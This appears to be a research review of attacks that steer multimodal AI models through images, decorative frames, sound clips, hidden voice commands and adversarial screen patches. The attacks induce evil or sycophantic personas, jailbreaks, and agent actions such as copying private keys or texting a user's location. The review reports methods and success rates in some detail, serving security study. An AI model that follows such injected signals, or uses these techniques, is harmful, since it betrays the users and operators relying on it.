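Zhang and colleagues defined a persona by sample answers, so every picture needed new answers and a new calculation. An attacker can avoid this by targeting the model's internal state instead. If a model is in a recognisable state whenever it flatters the user, an image that produces this state should make it flatter them whatever they ask. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and the security company HiddenLayer used this principle to make whole images. In November 2026, a group at Caltech used it to make decorative borders that fit around the user's own photo.

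### A trait as a direction

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the token's vector a little. Researchers call the vector at a given layer an activation. To find a trait, they collect two sets of replies, one in which the model shows the trait and one in which it doesn't, then average the activations in each set and subtract:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

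If the replies differ mainly in the trait, then the subject matter and grammar roughly cancel out, and v points from "without" to "with". This is a steering vector. To use it, a researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + α · v

Suppose an activation contained two numbers instead of thousands, and its average was (3, 1) when the model flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Then v is (2, 0). If the activation during an ordinary reply is (1, 4), adding v once moves it to (3, 4). This raises the first number to the value typical of flattery and leaves the second, which might carry the subject of the reply, unchanged. Subtracting v pushes the model away from flattery.

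Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors like this from pairs of multiple-choice answers. They prompted Llama 2 with the claim that people should eat only dessert for every meal and asked for its opinion. Its response called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector and advised against it when they subtracted the vector.

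Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, credit Chen and colleagues with extending the method in 2025 to persona vectors, which are built from a plain-language description of a trait. The model answers the same questions under two standing instructions, one calling for the trait and one discouraging it, and the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied this procedure to a list of 240 traits, so adding a new trait takes little extra work.

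The procedure needs a model that will write replies showing the trait. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil replies. A vector from a further-trained variant of the same model worked on the original, so the refusal did not mean the model lacked the trait.

A persona vector can also contain more than its name suggests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted evil replies into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people who challenge the speaker, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. The second and third were rare, so "evil" in these experiments mostly means harm as a means to an end and cruelty for pleasure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors partly overlap with the model's tendency to refuse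 requests. Strong steering can also damage the text. In one of that paper's tests, suppressing hallucination in a Llama model lowered coherence to 40%.

Adding a steering vector directly requires control of the running model, so steering began as a tool for researchers and developers. But multimodal models process pictures in the same layers as text. Gan, Fu and colleagues showed in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* that vectors taken from a text-only model also steer the multimodal model built on it. This made it reasonable to look for a picture that would shift the activations in the same way as an added vector.

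### VISOR: an image in place of a vector

Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, looked for such pictures for two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2. They ran each model with a neutral picture, added a steering vector to the activations, and used the resulting activations as a target. Then they removed the vector and adjusted the picture to bring the activations as close as possible to the target. One finished picture worked across many questions.

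They tested three behaviours: refusing requests, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and accepting shutdown or deletion. Only the second is clearly a persona in the sense of a character trait. Every test question came with two fixed answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and the score depended on the probabilities the model gave them:

score = 100 × P(answer that shows it) / [ P(answer that shows it) + P(answer that does not) ]

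For example, if a model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.3 and the disagreeing answer 0.1, it scores 75 for sycophancy on that question.

Balakrishnan and Phute (2025), in *VISOR++*, then built a single image for both models by searching for a picture that reduced the sum of their errors. This was difficult because the models use different encoders and turn a picture into different numbers of tokens, 576 for LLaVA and 64 for Idefics2. The table gives both papers' scores in pairs, first for an attempt to strengthen the behaviour and then for an attempt to weaken it.

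| Behaviour and model | No steering | Steering vector | Image for one model | Image for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA | 64 | 93 / 33 | 83 / 42 | 80 / 35 |
| Refusal, Idefics2 | 52 | 82 / 30 | 94 / 23 | 91 / 29 |
| Accepting shutdown, LLaVA | 52 | 61 / 41 | 60 / 37 | 58 / 37 |
| Accepting shutdown, Idefics2 | 46 | 63 / 31 | 68 / 34 | 63 / 37 |
| Sycophancy, LLaVA | 69 | 73 / 39 | 70 / 39 | 70 / 62 |
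| Sycophancy, Idefics2 | 76 | 76 / 37 | 76 / 39 | 76 / 58 |

On refusal and shutdown, the images worked about as well as the steering vectors, and an image made for both models worked almost as well as one made for a single model. The images made both models much less sycophantic but hardly more so, which makes them less useful to an attacker who wants a flattering assistant. Phute and Balakrishnan attribute the small increase to the models' high starting scores. The steering vectors raised sycophancy little more than the images did, and a written instruction to be agreeable slightly lowered the scores, so sycophancy may be hard to raise on this test.

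The test also can't show whether a user would notice a change of character, because the models only chose between prepared answers. The images did leave the models' general knowledge intact. Accuracy on about 14,000 exam questions on unrelated subjects never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Balakrishnan and Phute tried the shared images on seven other models and describe the transfer as weak. Among the images meant to weaken the behaviours, the largest effects were on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, whose share of sycophantic answers fell from 46% to 39%, a difference of three or four answers on a 50-question test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as sycophantic with these images as with a random one. The images meant to strengthen the behaviours moved only the GPT-4 models in the intended direction.

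A VISOR image would be awkward for persona injection because it replaces the picture the user wants to ask about. VISOR set no limit on how far the pixels could change, since its intended uses didn't require any particular photo.

### SteeringFrames: leaving the photo alone

Bissenali and colleagues solved this problem by confining the signal to a decorative border, which takes up about 23% of the image and leaves the photo visible. They trained each frame on many photos and questions at once so that it would work on new ones.

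The training target is again a steered model. The researchers give the model a photo in the untrained frame, add the persona vector while it replies, and record the activations. Then they remove the vector and adjust the frame so that the model reaches the same activations. This target doesn't specify any wording, which mattered in a related test. When they trained a frame to force a compliant opening phrase, Google's Gemma 3 produced the phrase and then refused the request.

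Matching thousands of numbers through a narrow border is difficult, and the way of measuring the error decides whether it works. Let d be the gap between the activation that the frame produces and the activation of the steered model. Bissenali and colleagues split the gap into the part that lies along the trait direction and everything else. Leaving out some averaging and scaling, the error is:

error = (part of d along v)² + λ × (size of the rest of d)²

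The first term shifts the trait, and the second keeps the other activations close to those of a model that still produces coherent text. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The earlier example shows why the split helps. The steered model is at (3, 4), and the untrained frame leaves the model at (1, 4). The gap along the trait direction is 2, so the squared error is 4, all of it along that direction. Now suppose the activation has 3,584 numbers, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a change to the frame closes the trait gap completely but shifts each of the other 3,583 numbers by 0.05. The squares of these small shifts add up to about 9.

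An error measure that weights all the numbers equally would rise from 4 to 9, so training would discard the change even though it did exactly what the attacker wanted. If λ is one quarter, the split error instead falls from 4 to about 2.2, and training keeps the change.

The researchers tested both terms using frames meant to remove a model's tendency to refuse. With an unsplit error, about four-fifths of the refusal direction remained and the frame had no effect. With the trait term alone, the frame removed the direction almost entirely, but 307 of the model's 313 replies were empty. Partway through that training run, the model had answered two requests with lists of hair products. The researchers didn't publish the same comparison for persona frames, but the reasoning should apply to them too.

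These refusal-removing frames also averaged a 52% success rate on a standard jailbreaking benchmark, compared with 46% for the strongest of four earlier methods. That earlier method did better on one of the three models.

### Four personas

Bissenali and colleagues trained frames to induce evil and sycophancy in three open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. They also made Shakespearean and Gen Z slang frames, but only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

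The evil test used 56 questions and produced 1,120 replies per model. The sycophancy test used 180 social prompts, and the tests of the two styles used 200 everyday instructions held out from training. The researchers also trained sound clips for some of these personas.

The personas are obvious in the published conversations, although the replies are still about the pictures. When a user shows the evil model a picture of a boat and asks what it would do if it owned the boat, it talks about hostile canals and world conquest. With the sycophantic frame, the model praises a user's dollhouse at length and then calls the user "sweetie". The Shakespearean model correctly describes a donut as having Halloween colours and gives it 9 out of 10. It also mentions the border in two replies about a ski slope, describing the scene as lying within "thy phantasmagoric frame".

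To compare personas scored on different scales, the researchers report how much of the direct intervention's effect each frame recovers:

recovery = (score with frame − normal score) / (score with vector − normal score)

If a model scores 10 normally, 70 with the vector and 50 with the frame, the frame recovers 40/60, or 67%, of the vector's effect. GPT-4.1 mini judged the replies for the main results, and two other models then scored the same replies.

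| Persona | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, three models | 67% | 41% | 47% |
| Evil, five models, including two tested with sound | 148% | 134% | 126% |
| Shakespearean, one model | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| Gen Z slang, one model | 132% | 175% | 139% |

The frames clearly changed how the models talked, since every judge found a gain for every persona. The size of the gain is much less certain. For sycophancy, it was two-thirds of the vector's effect under one judge and less than half under the other two, although all three scored the same replies.

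The sycophancy test comes from *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which defines praise as excessive when it exceeds what the person's contribution deserves. For example, praise for solving 5 + 5 may suit a child but would be flattery for a mathematics professor. The test agreed with human annotators considerably better than a language model did when it simply judged whether praise was excessive. But the test still relies on a language model to find the praise and grade its strength, so a stricter or more lenient grader can change the result.

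SteeringFrames also uses "sycophancy" to mean excessive praise, whereas VISOR used it to mean agreement with the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a model can disagree with someone while praising them too much, or agree without praise. SteeringFrames therefore showed that a picture can make a model praise users excessively, but not that it can make a model agree with them, which is what VISOR had tried and failed to do. Excessive praise is easier to notice than quiet endorsement of a user's mistakes, and perhaps less dangerous.

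### Why a score above the target is a warning

The evil results are the hardest to interpret, even though they look like the strongest in the table. Training optimizes a frame to imitate the steered model, so a perfect imitation would score 100%. A score of 148% means the frame made the model look considerably more evil than the steering vector did.

Bissenali and colleagues attribute most of the excess to their judge's broad standard. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt for such a judge, with instructions to rate how harmful, dangerous or unethical a reply is from 0 to 100. Careless medical advice and a villain's speech would both score high on this scale, so a frame that induced some other kind of bad behaviour would get a top score for "evil". The two extra judges also put the evil results above 100%, but they don't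 rule out this possibility, because a different model applying the same broad standard would be expected to give similar scores.

The judge probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the Gen Z frame also beat its target under all three judges, and a prompt about harm can't explain a result about slang. Frames may sometimes push a persona further than the vector does. The researchers add the vector only while the model writes its reply, whereas the frame is already in the context when the model reads the question. Nobody has tested whether this difference in timing explains the result.

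A better check would use a judge that scores the specific trait. The researchers already had one, which they used to select the replies for building the persona vectors. Scores from human readers would also help, but the paper reports none for the persona replies.

Other work suggests that small misalignment rates deserve particular caution. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of replies with different judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise studies in this area for relying on roughly 50 questions. SteeringFrames used 56, with twenty replies to each, which makes the average for those questions more precise but doesn't test the model in new situations. Even so, the evil frame's effect on Qwen2.5-VL is far too large to be an artefact of this kind, since about two-thirds of the replies counted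 as misaligned with the frame and almost none did without it.

### Holding the trait direction fixed

Because of the judge problem, it is unclear whether a frame works through the trait direction or disrupts the model in some other way. To test this on Qwen2.5-VL, Bissenali and colleagues set the part of the activation along the trained direction to its average value with an untrained frame. They did this at every layer, while the model read the question and wrote its reply, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In the two-number example, if the trained frame moves the activation to (2.8, 4.3), the intervention resets it to (1, 4.3).

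| Intervention, with the evil frame in place | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Evil direction held fixed | 4.9% |
| Refusal direction held fixed | 62.5% |
| Larger change along a random direction | 79.7% |

Holding the evil direction fixed removed 93% of the frame's effect. The comparisons rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any interference with the activations would have stopped the frame from working. The same intervention did nothing to a model with an untrained frame, so it doesn't work by making models behave better in general.

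The researchers repeated the test with a frame that makes the model refuse ordinary questions about pictures. The frame reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 4.2%, and holding the refusal direction fixed raised it back to 57.8%. The method thus worked for two quite different behaviours, although only on one model.

This is the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't depend much on how the judge defines evil. The judge scored replies the same way in every condition, and only the intervention changed. The result shows that the frame's effect requires this direction, but not that the direction represents only evil. The paper's persona directions partly overlap, so some of the frame's effect may be common to several personas.

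The last row of the table is odd because a random change *increased* the share of misaligned replies by 13 percentage points. The change may have weakened whatever was still keeping some replies decent, or it may have made replies stranger in ways that the judge counted as misaligned. If the second explanation is right, general disruption can raise the misalignment score, which would help explain how the evil frames beat their target. The researchers don't report the effect of a random change without the frame, which would help decide between the two explanations.

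### Would anyone notice the frame?

Bissenali and colleagues asked 15 unpaid adult volunteers to pick the more suspicious image from each of a series of pairs. Each person answered 20 questions. When a trained frame appeared next to the same frame before training, volunteers picked the trained one 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 77%); 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. Volunteers picked images from the four earlier jailbreaking methods over an untrained frame 75% to 94% of the time.

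The frames are clearly less conspicuous than the earlier attacks, some of which cover the photo in noise or replace it with a page of text. As the researchers acknowledge, the study is too small to show that training leaves no visible trace. Their best estimate is that trained frames look slightly more suspicious.

The comparison also favored the attacker, because both pictures had a decorative border. The volunteers never compared a framed photo with the same photo unframed, as most people would expect to see it in an email or on a website. On the other hand, the volunteers, unlike ordinary users, had been told to look for something suspicious. The study used only the Shakespearean, Gen Z, refusal and jailbreaking frames, so there is no direct evidence about the evil and sycophantic ones.

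### What an attacker would still need

Like the earlier computed signals, a frame requires white-box access to build and is made for one model, because both the trait direction and the effect of pixels on it differ between models. Bissenali and colleagues leave transfer between model families to future work, and the weak results of VISOR++ suggest that it will be difficult. The restriction is looser for products built on open models, since a frame that made a base model deliberately underperform also worked on two further-trained versions of it. The researchers did not test whether persona frames still work after such training.

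The frame's effect also depends on its position. It lines up exactly with the squares into which Qwen2.5-VL divides an image, and moving a jailbreaking frame by two pixels removed most of its effect. Uploading the framed photo directly preserves this alignment, but showing it to an agent in a screenshot usually doesn't.

It is also unclear how long a persona lasts. The published conversations contain two questions each, and the scores don't track the persona over a longer exchange. The researchers also didn't check whether a model given an evil or sycophantic frame still gets facts right, although Phute and Balakrishnan did check this for their images. A flattering assistant is mostly a nuisance unless it also becomes less accurate, in which case it could mislead the people who rely on it.

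## Sound clips that change how a model speaks

Bissenali and colleagues used the same method to train short sounds, such as a chime or rain on a roof, that come before the user's speech, which is unchanged. The clip lasts two seconds on Qwen2.5-Omni and eight on Ultravox, an open voice model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and becomes 50 audio tokens in both models.

The evil clips raised both models' misalignment scores above those of the directly steered models, according to all three judges. These two results are part of the 148% average for the evil persona, so they are open to the same doubt, because the judge scored misbehaviour in general. The researchers held the evil direction fixed only on Qwen2.5-VL, so there is less reason to think the clips work through that direction than to think the frames do.

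They also trained sycophancy clips for both models and plotted the scores, but the 67% average they report for sycophancy covers only the picture frames.

For Ultravox, the researchers took persona vectors from the underlying Llama model using only written text, then trained a sound to reproduce the resulting state. An attacker could therefore use a direction found in text to guide an attack through sound, without needing recordings of anyone behaving badly.

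### Are clips weaker than frames?

For the two speaking styles, the researchers trained clips on Qwen2.5-Omni and frames on Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows how much of the direct intervention's gain each one recovered.

| Style | Judge | Picture frame | Sound clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | GPT-4.1 mini | 87% | 26% |
| Shakespearean | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Shakespearean | GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 16% |
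| Gen Z slang | GPT-4.1 mini | 132% | 51% |
| Gen Z slang | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 175% | 67% |
| Gen Z slang | GPT-6 Luna | 139% | 63% |

Under every judge, the clips recovered a much smaller share of the gain than the frames did. That doesn't establish that sound is less effective than pictures, because the models differ and each percentage is a share of the gain from direct steering in its own model. For example, if direct steering adds 80 points to a style score in one model and 40 in another, a frame that recovers half of the first gain and a clip that recovers all of the second would both add 40 points.

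Qwen2.5-Omni accepts both pictures and sound, so it would have allowed a fairer test, but the researchers report no frame for it. Their other results also give little reason to think sound is weak in general. The evil clips exceeded their target, and clips trained to make models comply with harmful requests did nearly as well as frames. On a scale from 0 to 1, those clips raised the average score of three audio models from 0.02 to 0.31, while frames raised the average for nine vision models from 0.05 to 0.39.

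In these tests the clip always came directly before the user's speech, so it is unclear whether a chime in the middle of a call would work. It is also unclear whether people would find the clips suspicious, because the 15 volunteers judged only pictures.

### Hiding a persona in a longer recording

A model receives a photograph all at once, but a recording may last an hour. A short signal then has to influence the model despite everything else in the recording. Recordings also reach models in ways that pictures usually don't. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a meeting gives it every participant's voice, and a request about a video includes the soundtrack.

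In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested dialog poisoning, the method used in the 2023 PandaGPT examples, on a much larger scale. They altered recordings of speech, music and everyday sounds so that the changes resemble the natural echo of a room, and trained each recording to work with many different user requests.

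Two of their ten planted replies promised a persona, one to talk like a pirate and the other to respond like a cat. Testing each of these on 13 open models, with 100 unfamiliar requests per model, gave 2,600 persona trials. The test covered five kinds of misbehaviour, including persona control, and the average success rate across the models was between 84% and 94% for each kind. SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, probably because it represents sound with only 1,000 tokens, which gives an attacker less fine control.

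This is direct evidence that sound can inject a persona, although a shallow one. Three language models judged whether each reply clearly showed the intended behaviour, and a promise in a pirate's voice could meet that standard by itself. The researchers did not measure whether the model still talked like a pirate several questions later, which is the goal of dialog poisoning. LLaVA lapsed in the 2023 cow dialogues, so the pirate voice may not last.

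Chen and colleagues also sent their recordings to three commercially hosted models. Persona control worked in 53% of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 71% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini and 55% on Mistral's larger Voxtral Small. The researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on a local model, so an attacker should expect lower rates from an untested recording. The first two services also run models closely related to the open ones used to build the attack. The Voxtral Small result is better evidence that the attack transfers to other models, because Voxtral Small shares an audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but uses a different language model.

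The attack worked less often in longer recordings. In a test on Google's small Gemma 3n, the researchers altered 15 seconds of a recording to make the model deny that it could hear anything. This worked in 97% of trials when the recording lasted one minute and 58% when it lasted ten. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. Longer recordings might weaken an injected persona too, but the researchers tested them only with the denial.

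The paper's title calls the changes imperceptible, but the researchers didn't test this with human listeners. They instead calculated how far each altered recording departed from an ordinary one with a natural echo. Their method did better on these measurements than simply adding noise, but the measurements don't show whether a person in a meeting would notice the changes.

The same technique made three models with access to tools carry out unauthorised actions, such as a web search or a file download. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the action. The attack worked less often, in 59% of trials, when it instructed Voxtral Mini to look up the user's calendar and email the entries to a stranger. The model often asked the user to confirm before sending. The researchers tested these single commands separately from the personas, so the study doesn't show what a model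 with a planted persona would do with someone's email account.

In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) trained sounds to make the open model SALMONN produce toxic text. People heard nothing meaningful in them, but the transcripts from SALMONN's own speech recogniser contained toxic speech in the first person. At least some computed sounds may therefore work partly as hidden language, unlike a soft prompt that corresponds to no words. However, they trained the sounds on 66 insulting sentences, so sounds trained to match a model's internal state might look quite different. The study also concerned jailbreaking rather than persona injection.

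### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

A sound clip that works when given to a model as a file may fail when played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort it. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested this in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). They played computed noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the open model Qwen2-Audio. Noise trained to withstand the distortions made the model produce the chosen phrase in all ten runs, while noise trained without regard to them never worked.

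The attack made the model write "Hey Qwen", the kind of phrase that wakes a voice assistant. Sadasivan and colleagues checked only whether the model wrote the phrase, and did not use it to activate an assistant. The recording also didn't contain a user's question, which would have competed with the noise. Speeding up or slowing down the recorded sound by a fifth stopped the attack completely. Making one model write a fixed phrase is much less than giving it a persona that lasts through a conversation.

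*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a similar test of a speech recogniser, which only turns speech into text. After playback through a loudspeaker and recording on smartphones, the recogniser's word error rate was about 7% for ordinary speech and 78% for altered speech. The alterations therefore still worked after being played aloud and recorded, at least with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. But the attack only had to make the transcript wrong, which is much easier than making a model speak in a particular manner.

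Neither Bissenali and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report playing their persona sounds through a real loudspeaker. This gap matters most for assistants that listen to a room. A sound hidden in an uploaded video doesn't have to pass through a microphone. However, video sites and calls usually compress audio, which can weaken a signal that the attacker hasn't trained to survive compression.

### A second voice while the user is speaking

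An attacker can use a second voice instead of a computed signal if the model will obey it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a black-box attack by someone near a user who is talking to an agent. The attacker can only add sound to what the microphone picks up. They can't see the model's weights or standing instructions, and they can't control what the user says.

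The researchers disguised spoken commands in ten ways. Some used ultrasound, which people can't hear but imperfections in a microphone can turn back into a signal within the microphone's normal range. Others distorted the speech until it resembled background noise, or used fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language that the user might hear but not understand.

They tested 11 models in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools, covering areas such as banking and home security. In one example, the user asks for the air conditioning to be turned up while the hidden command tells the agent to switch off the burglar alarm. Another model, Qwen-Max, counted an attack as successful if the agent's response and tool calls showed that it had followed the attacker's command. In every test, the attack was meant to make the agent carry out a single command rather than adopt a persona.

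The hidden commands succeeded in 49% of trials on average. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Followed the attacker | Completed the user's task, no attack | Completed the user's task, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 69% | 93% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-4o Audio (preview) | 50% | 83% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45% | 94% | 35% |
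| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27% | 42% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that better audio understanding makes a model easier to attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the hardest model to hijack, fits this explanation because it also failed most of the user's requests when there was no attack. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed as many ordinary requests as Gemini 3 Pro and followed the attacker's instructions much less often, so something other than ability must matter too.

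Success varied even more with how the command was disguised than with the model, averaging 82% for one kind of ultrasound command and 6% for whispered ones. The ultrasound effect depends on a physical microphone, but the researchers built this benchmark by mixing audio digitally, so their tests with real equipment are better evidence than the 82% figure.

In those tests, the average success rate across the ten disguises was 69% when the loudspeaker pointed straight at the device from half a metre away and 28% when it was at a right angle. Commands in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five metres. Those 12 cases show that the attack can work across a room, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

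The researchers then tried the attack on a commercial smartphone running the Doubao assistant, with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory. Ultrasound commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. With dialects and foreign languages, people often noticed a voice but did not understand it. In one demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to its user's live location. This is more serious than a simulated tool call because a commercial device completed a harmful action.

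Users might notice this kind of attack because the agent often fails to do what they asked. Across the 11 models, completion of the user's own task fell from 76% to 25%. A persona could let the agent complete the task and change only how it does so, but nobody in these experiments tried to plant one with a second voice. The exact rates may no longer hold, since even Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest commercial models tested, is older than the leading models of late 2026.

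### Tone of voice

Speech also conveys tone, which a transcript loses. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tone affects how readily a model complies with harmful requests. A synthetic voice read the same words neutrally and in five other styles, including an authoritative one and a friendly one. The speaker is the attacker, so this is jailbreaking rather than persona injection.

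The requests were set in a fictional story used in an earlier jailbreak. Averaged over three sets of requests, GPT-4o Realtime complied with 48% in a neutral voice and 54% to 57% in the other styles. Qwen2.5-Omni complied with 61% in the neutral voice and 74% to 77% in the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied little, complying with 87% in the neutral voice and 85% to 89% in the others.

Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 10 to 20 percentage points, but their results average only 6 to 8 points for each style across the three models. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the change of tone may have produced part of the gain by reducing broken replies rather than by increasing compliance. 87% of failed spoken attacks on this model ended in replies that broke off early or repeated themselves, not in refusals.

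Without the story, tone made almost no difference. An urgent voice raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime, about two more replies out of 300, and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, about four more. Tone seems mainly to have strengthened a jailbreak that already worked, at least on some models.

The experiment measured whether a model complied with a request, not whether its persona changed. An outsider who speaks in a meeting or a video could still make use of tone, because a filter that checks only the transcript would miss it. A test of this would need to pair an innocent user's question with the outsider's voice and measure how the model speaks in its later replies.

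## Adversarial patches on the screen: from altered output to completed action

An agent receives an attacker's picture as part of a screenshot, not as the original file. The picture fills a small area among windows, icons and text, and the agent's software may label or shrink the screenshot before the model processes it. A signal that works in an uploaded photo may therefore fail in a screenshot. Research on agents has mostly tried to trigger a single action, such as copying a file, and has not tested persona injection.

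### Patches in a wallpaper and a social media post

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) hid computed signals in "malicious image patches". They placed one kind of patch in a desktop wallpaper and another in a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. They tested both on agents in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment for everyday Windows tasks.

These agents have three parts. A screen parser finds the icons, images and text in the screenshot, draws numbered boxes on it, and lists what it found. A multimodal model, in this case one of Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models, receives the list, the marked-up screenshot and the user's request, then writes out its reasoning and a short program for the next action. The agent's software runs the program.

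Each part limits the attacker. If the parser drew a box across the patch, it would cover some of the patch's pixels, so the researchers chose areas that the parser left unmarked and checked that their changes did not make it add a box. They also had to allow for the software resizing the screenshot before the model saw it. The model had to write the attacker's program in exactly the right format, or the software would not run it. The patch also had to override the request, standing instructions and list of screen elements, which together came to about 4,000 tokens on the desktop and 5,200 on the social media page.

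The patches covered about 14% of the screen in the wallpaper and 12% in the post. No colour value changed by more than 25/255, and in the wallpaper the changes faded toward the edges of the patch.

The researchers trained each patch to make the model write out a complete malicious program, because an agent steered only toward a general goal had often failed to write a working one. One patch's program filled the computer with junk data, and the other's opened a pornographic website.

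The researchers first trained each patch on one request and one screenshot. These patches often worked with new requests but never on a new screen. The researchers then trained patches on 12 requests and 12 screenshots in every combination, and tested them on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. The table gives the range of success rates across both programs and both locations. The attacks were less reliable when the model picked at random among the likely next tokens instead of always choosing the most probable one.

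| Patch and test | Most probable token | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one request and screen, tested on the same pair | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on one request and screen, tested on new requests | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Trained on one request and screen, tested on new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on many, tested on new requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Trained on many, tested on new requests and screens with a different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

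Training on varied examples solved much of the problem. But the screens varied less than a reader might infer from the table, because the patch stayed in the same place. Icons moved around the wallpaper but never covered the patch, and the attacker's post always came first in the feed. The results therefore provide little evidence of whether the attack would work if the agent had to scroll to the post.

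An agent may also be well into a task when it meets a patch. The researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest content on Bluesky, which meant opening a browser and finding the site. After it reached the site, they inserted the patch into saved screenshots of it. When the agent generated the most probable tokens and saw new screenshots, the junk-data patch worked in 67% of trials and the website patch in 42%. Both rates were 100% when the patch appeared at the start of a task, so the record of earlier steps seems to weaken the attack.

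A patch trained on three Llama models at once worked on all three in more than 90% of trials. It never worked on a fourth model, even though that model was an earlier version of one of the three, from before it was trained to follow instructions. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that a hijacked agent could spread the attack to other agents by reposting the picture, but they leave that to future work.

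A trial counted as a success if the model's output matched the malicious program exactly. The agent's software would normally run such a program, but these figures do not show whether it ran or what it did to the computer.

### From a command in the output to a change on the computer

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether their attacks led to completed actions. They put patches on two web pages, a software project page and a copy of a Chinese programming blog, and had agents visit the pages while doing harmless tasks. They ran every combination of 15 malicious goals, two pages, four harmless tasks and five models once, for a total of 600 cases. The goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a VPN service. They attacked each model with patches trained on that same model.

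They measured success at three points:

- The model's output contained the attacker's complete command. This happened in 507 cases, or 84.5%.
- The agent's software turned the output into the intended action, which meant opening a terminal (a window for typed commands) and entering the command. This happened in 282 cases, or 47.0%.
- A check of the virtual machine afterwards found the intended change, such as a copied file or a stopped service. This happened in 122 cases, or 20.3%.

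In about three-quarters of the 507 cases where the model produced the command, the attack did not cause the kind of change the attacker wanted. In 225 cases the command never became the right action, and in 160 of the other 282 the action did not have the intended effect.

| Model | Command in output | Correct action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
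| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |

The overall rate of 20.3% depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 completed attacks. The rate for the other four models together is 11.5%. A model's output alone can be misleading, most clearly for UI-TARS, which produced the attacker's command every time but never carried it out successfully.

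The models failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrapped the command in explanations or broke it into fragments that the software couldn't use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Even a correctly formed action could fail if the wrong window was active or the agent typed only part of the command.

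Several of these failures seem to reflect the agents' limited skill, which is poor protection. A more capable agent might finish what UI-TARS started, but it might also be better at detecting that the command was unrelated to its task. The experiment can't separate these effects because all five models were small.

Some of the first loss may also have happened before the agent was running. Liu and colleagues describe all 600 cases as online, but they also call the measure of the model's output "offline" and say some cases had already succeeded in offline validation. If they measured output on saved screenshots, the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% includes any effectiveness the patch lost when a browser displayed it on a live page. They name display, cropping and compression as causes of failure.

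The choice of tasks probably also helped the attacker. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal and write something there, so it only had to enter one extra command. An agent booking a hotel would have to depart much further from its task to run the same command. In one successful case, the agent copied the file the attacker had chosen, then went on preparing to install a program, as the user had asked. A user who checked only the finished task could easily have missed the copying.

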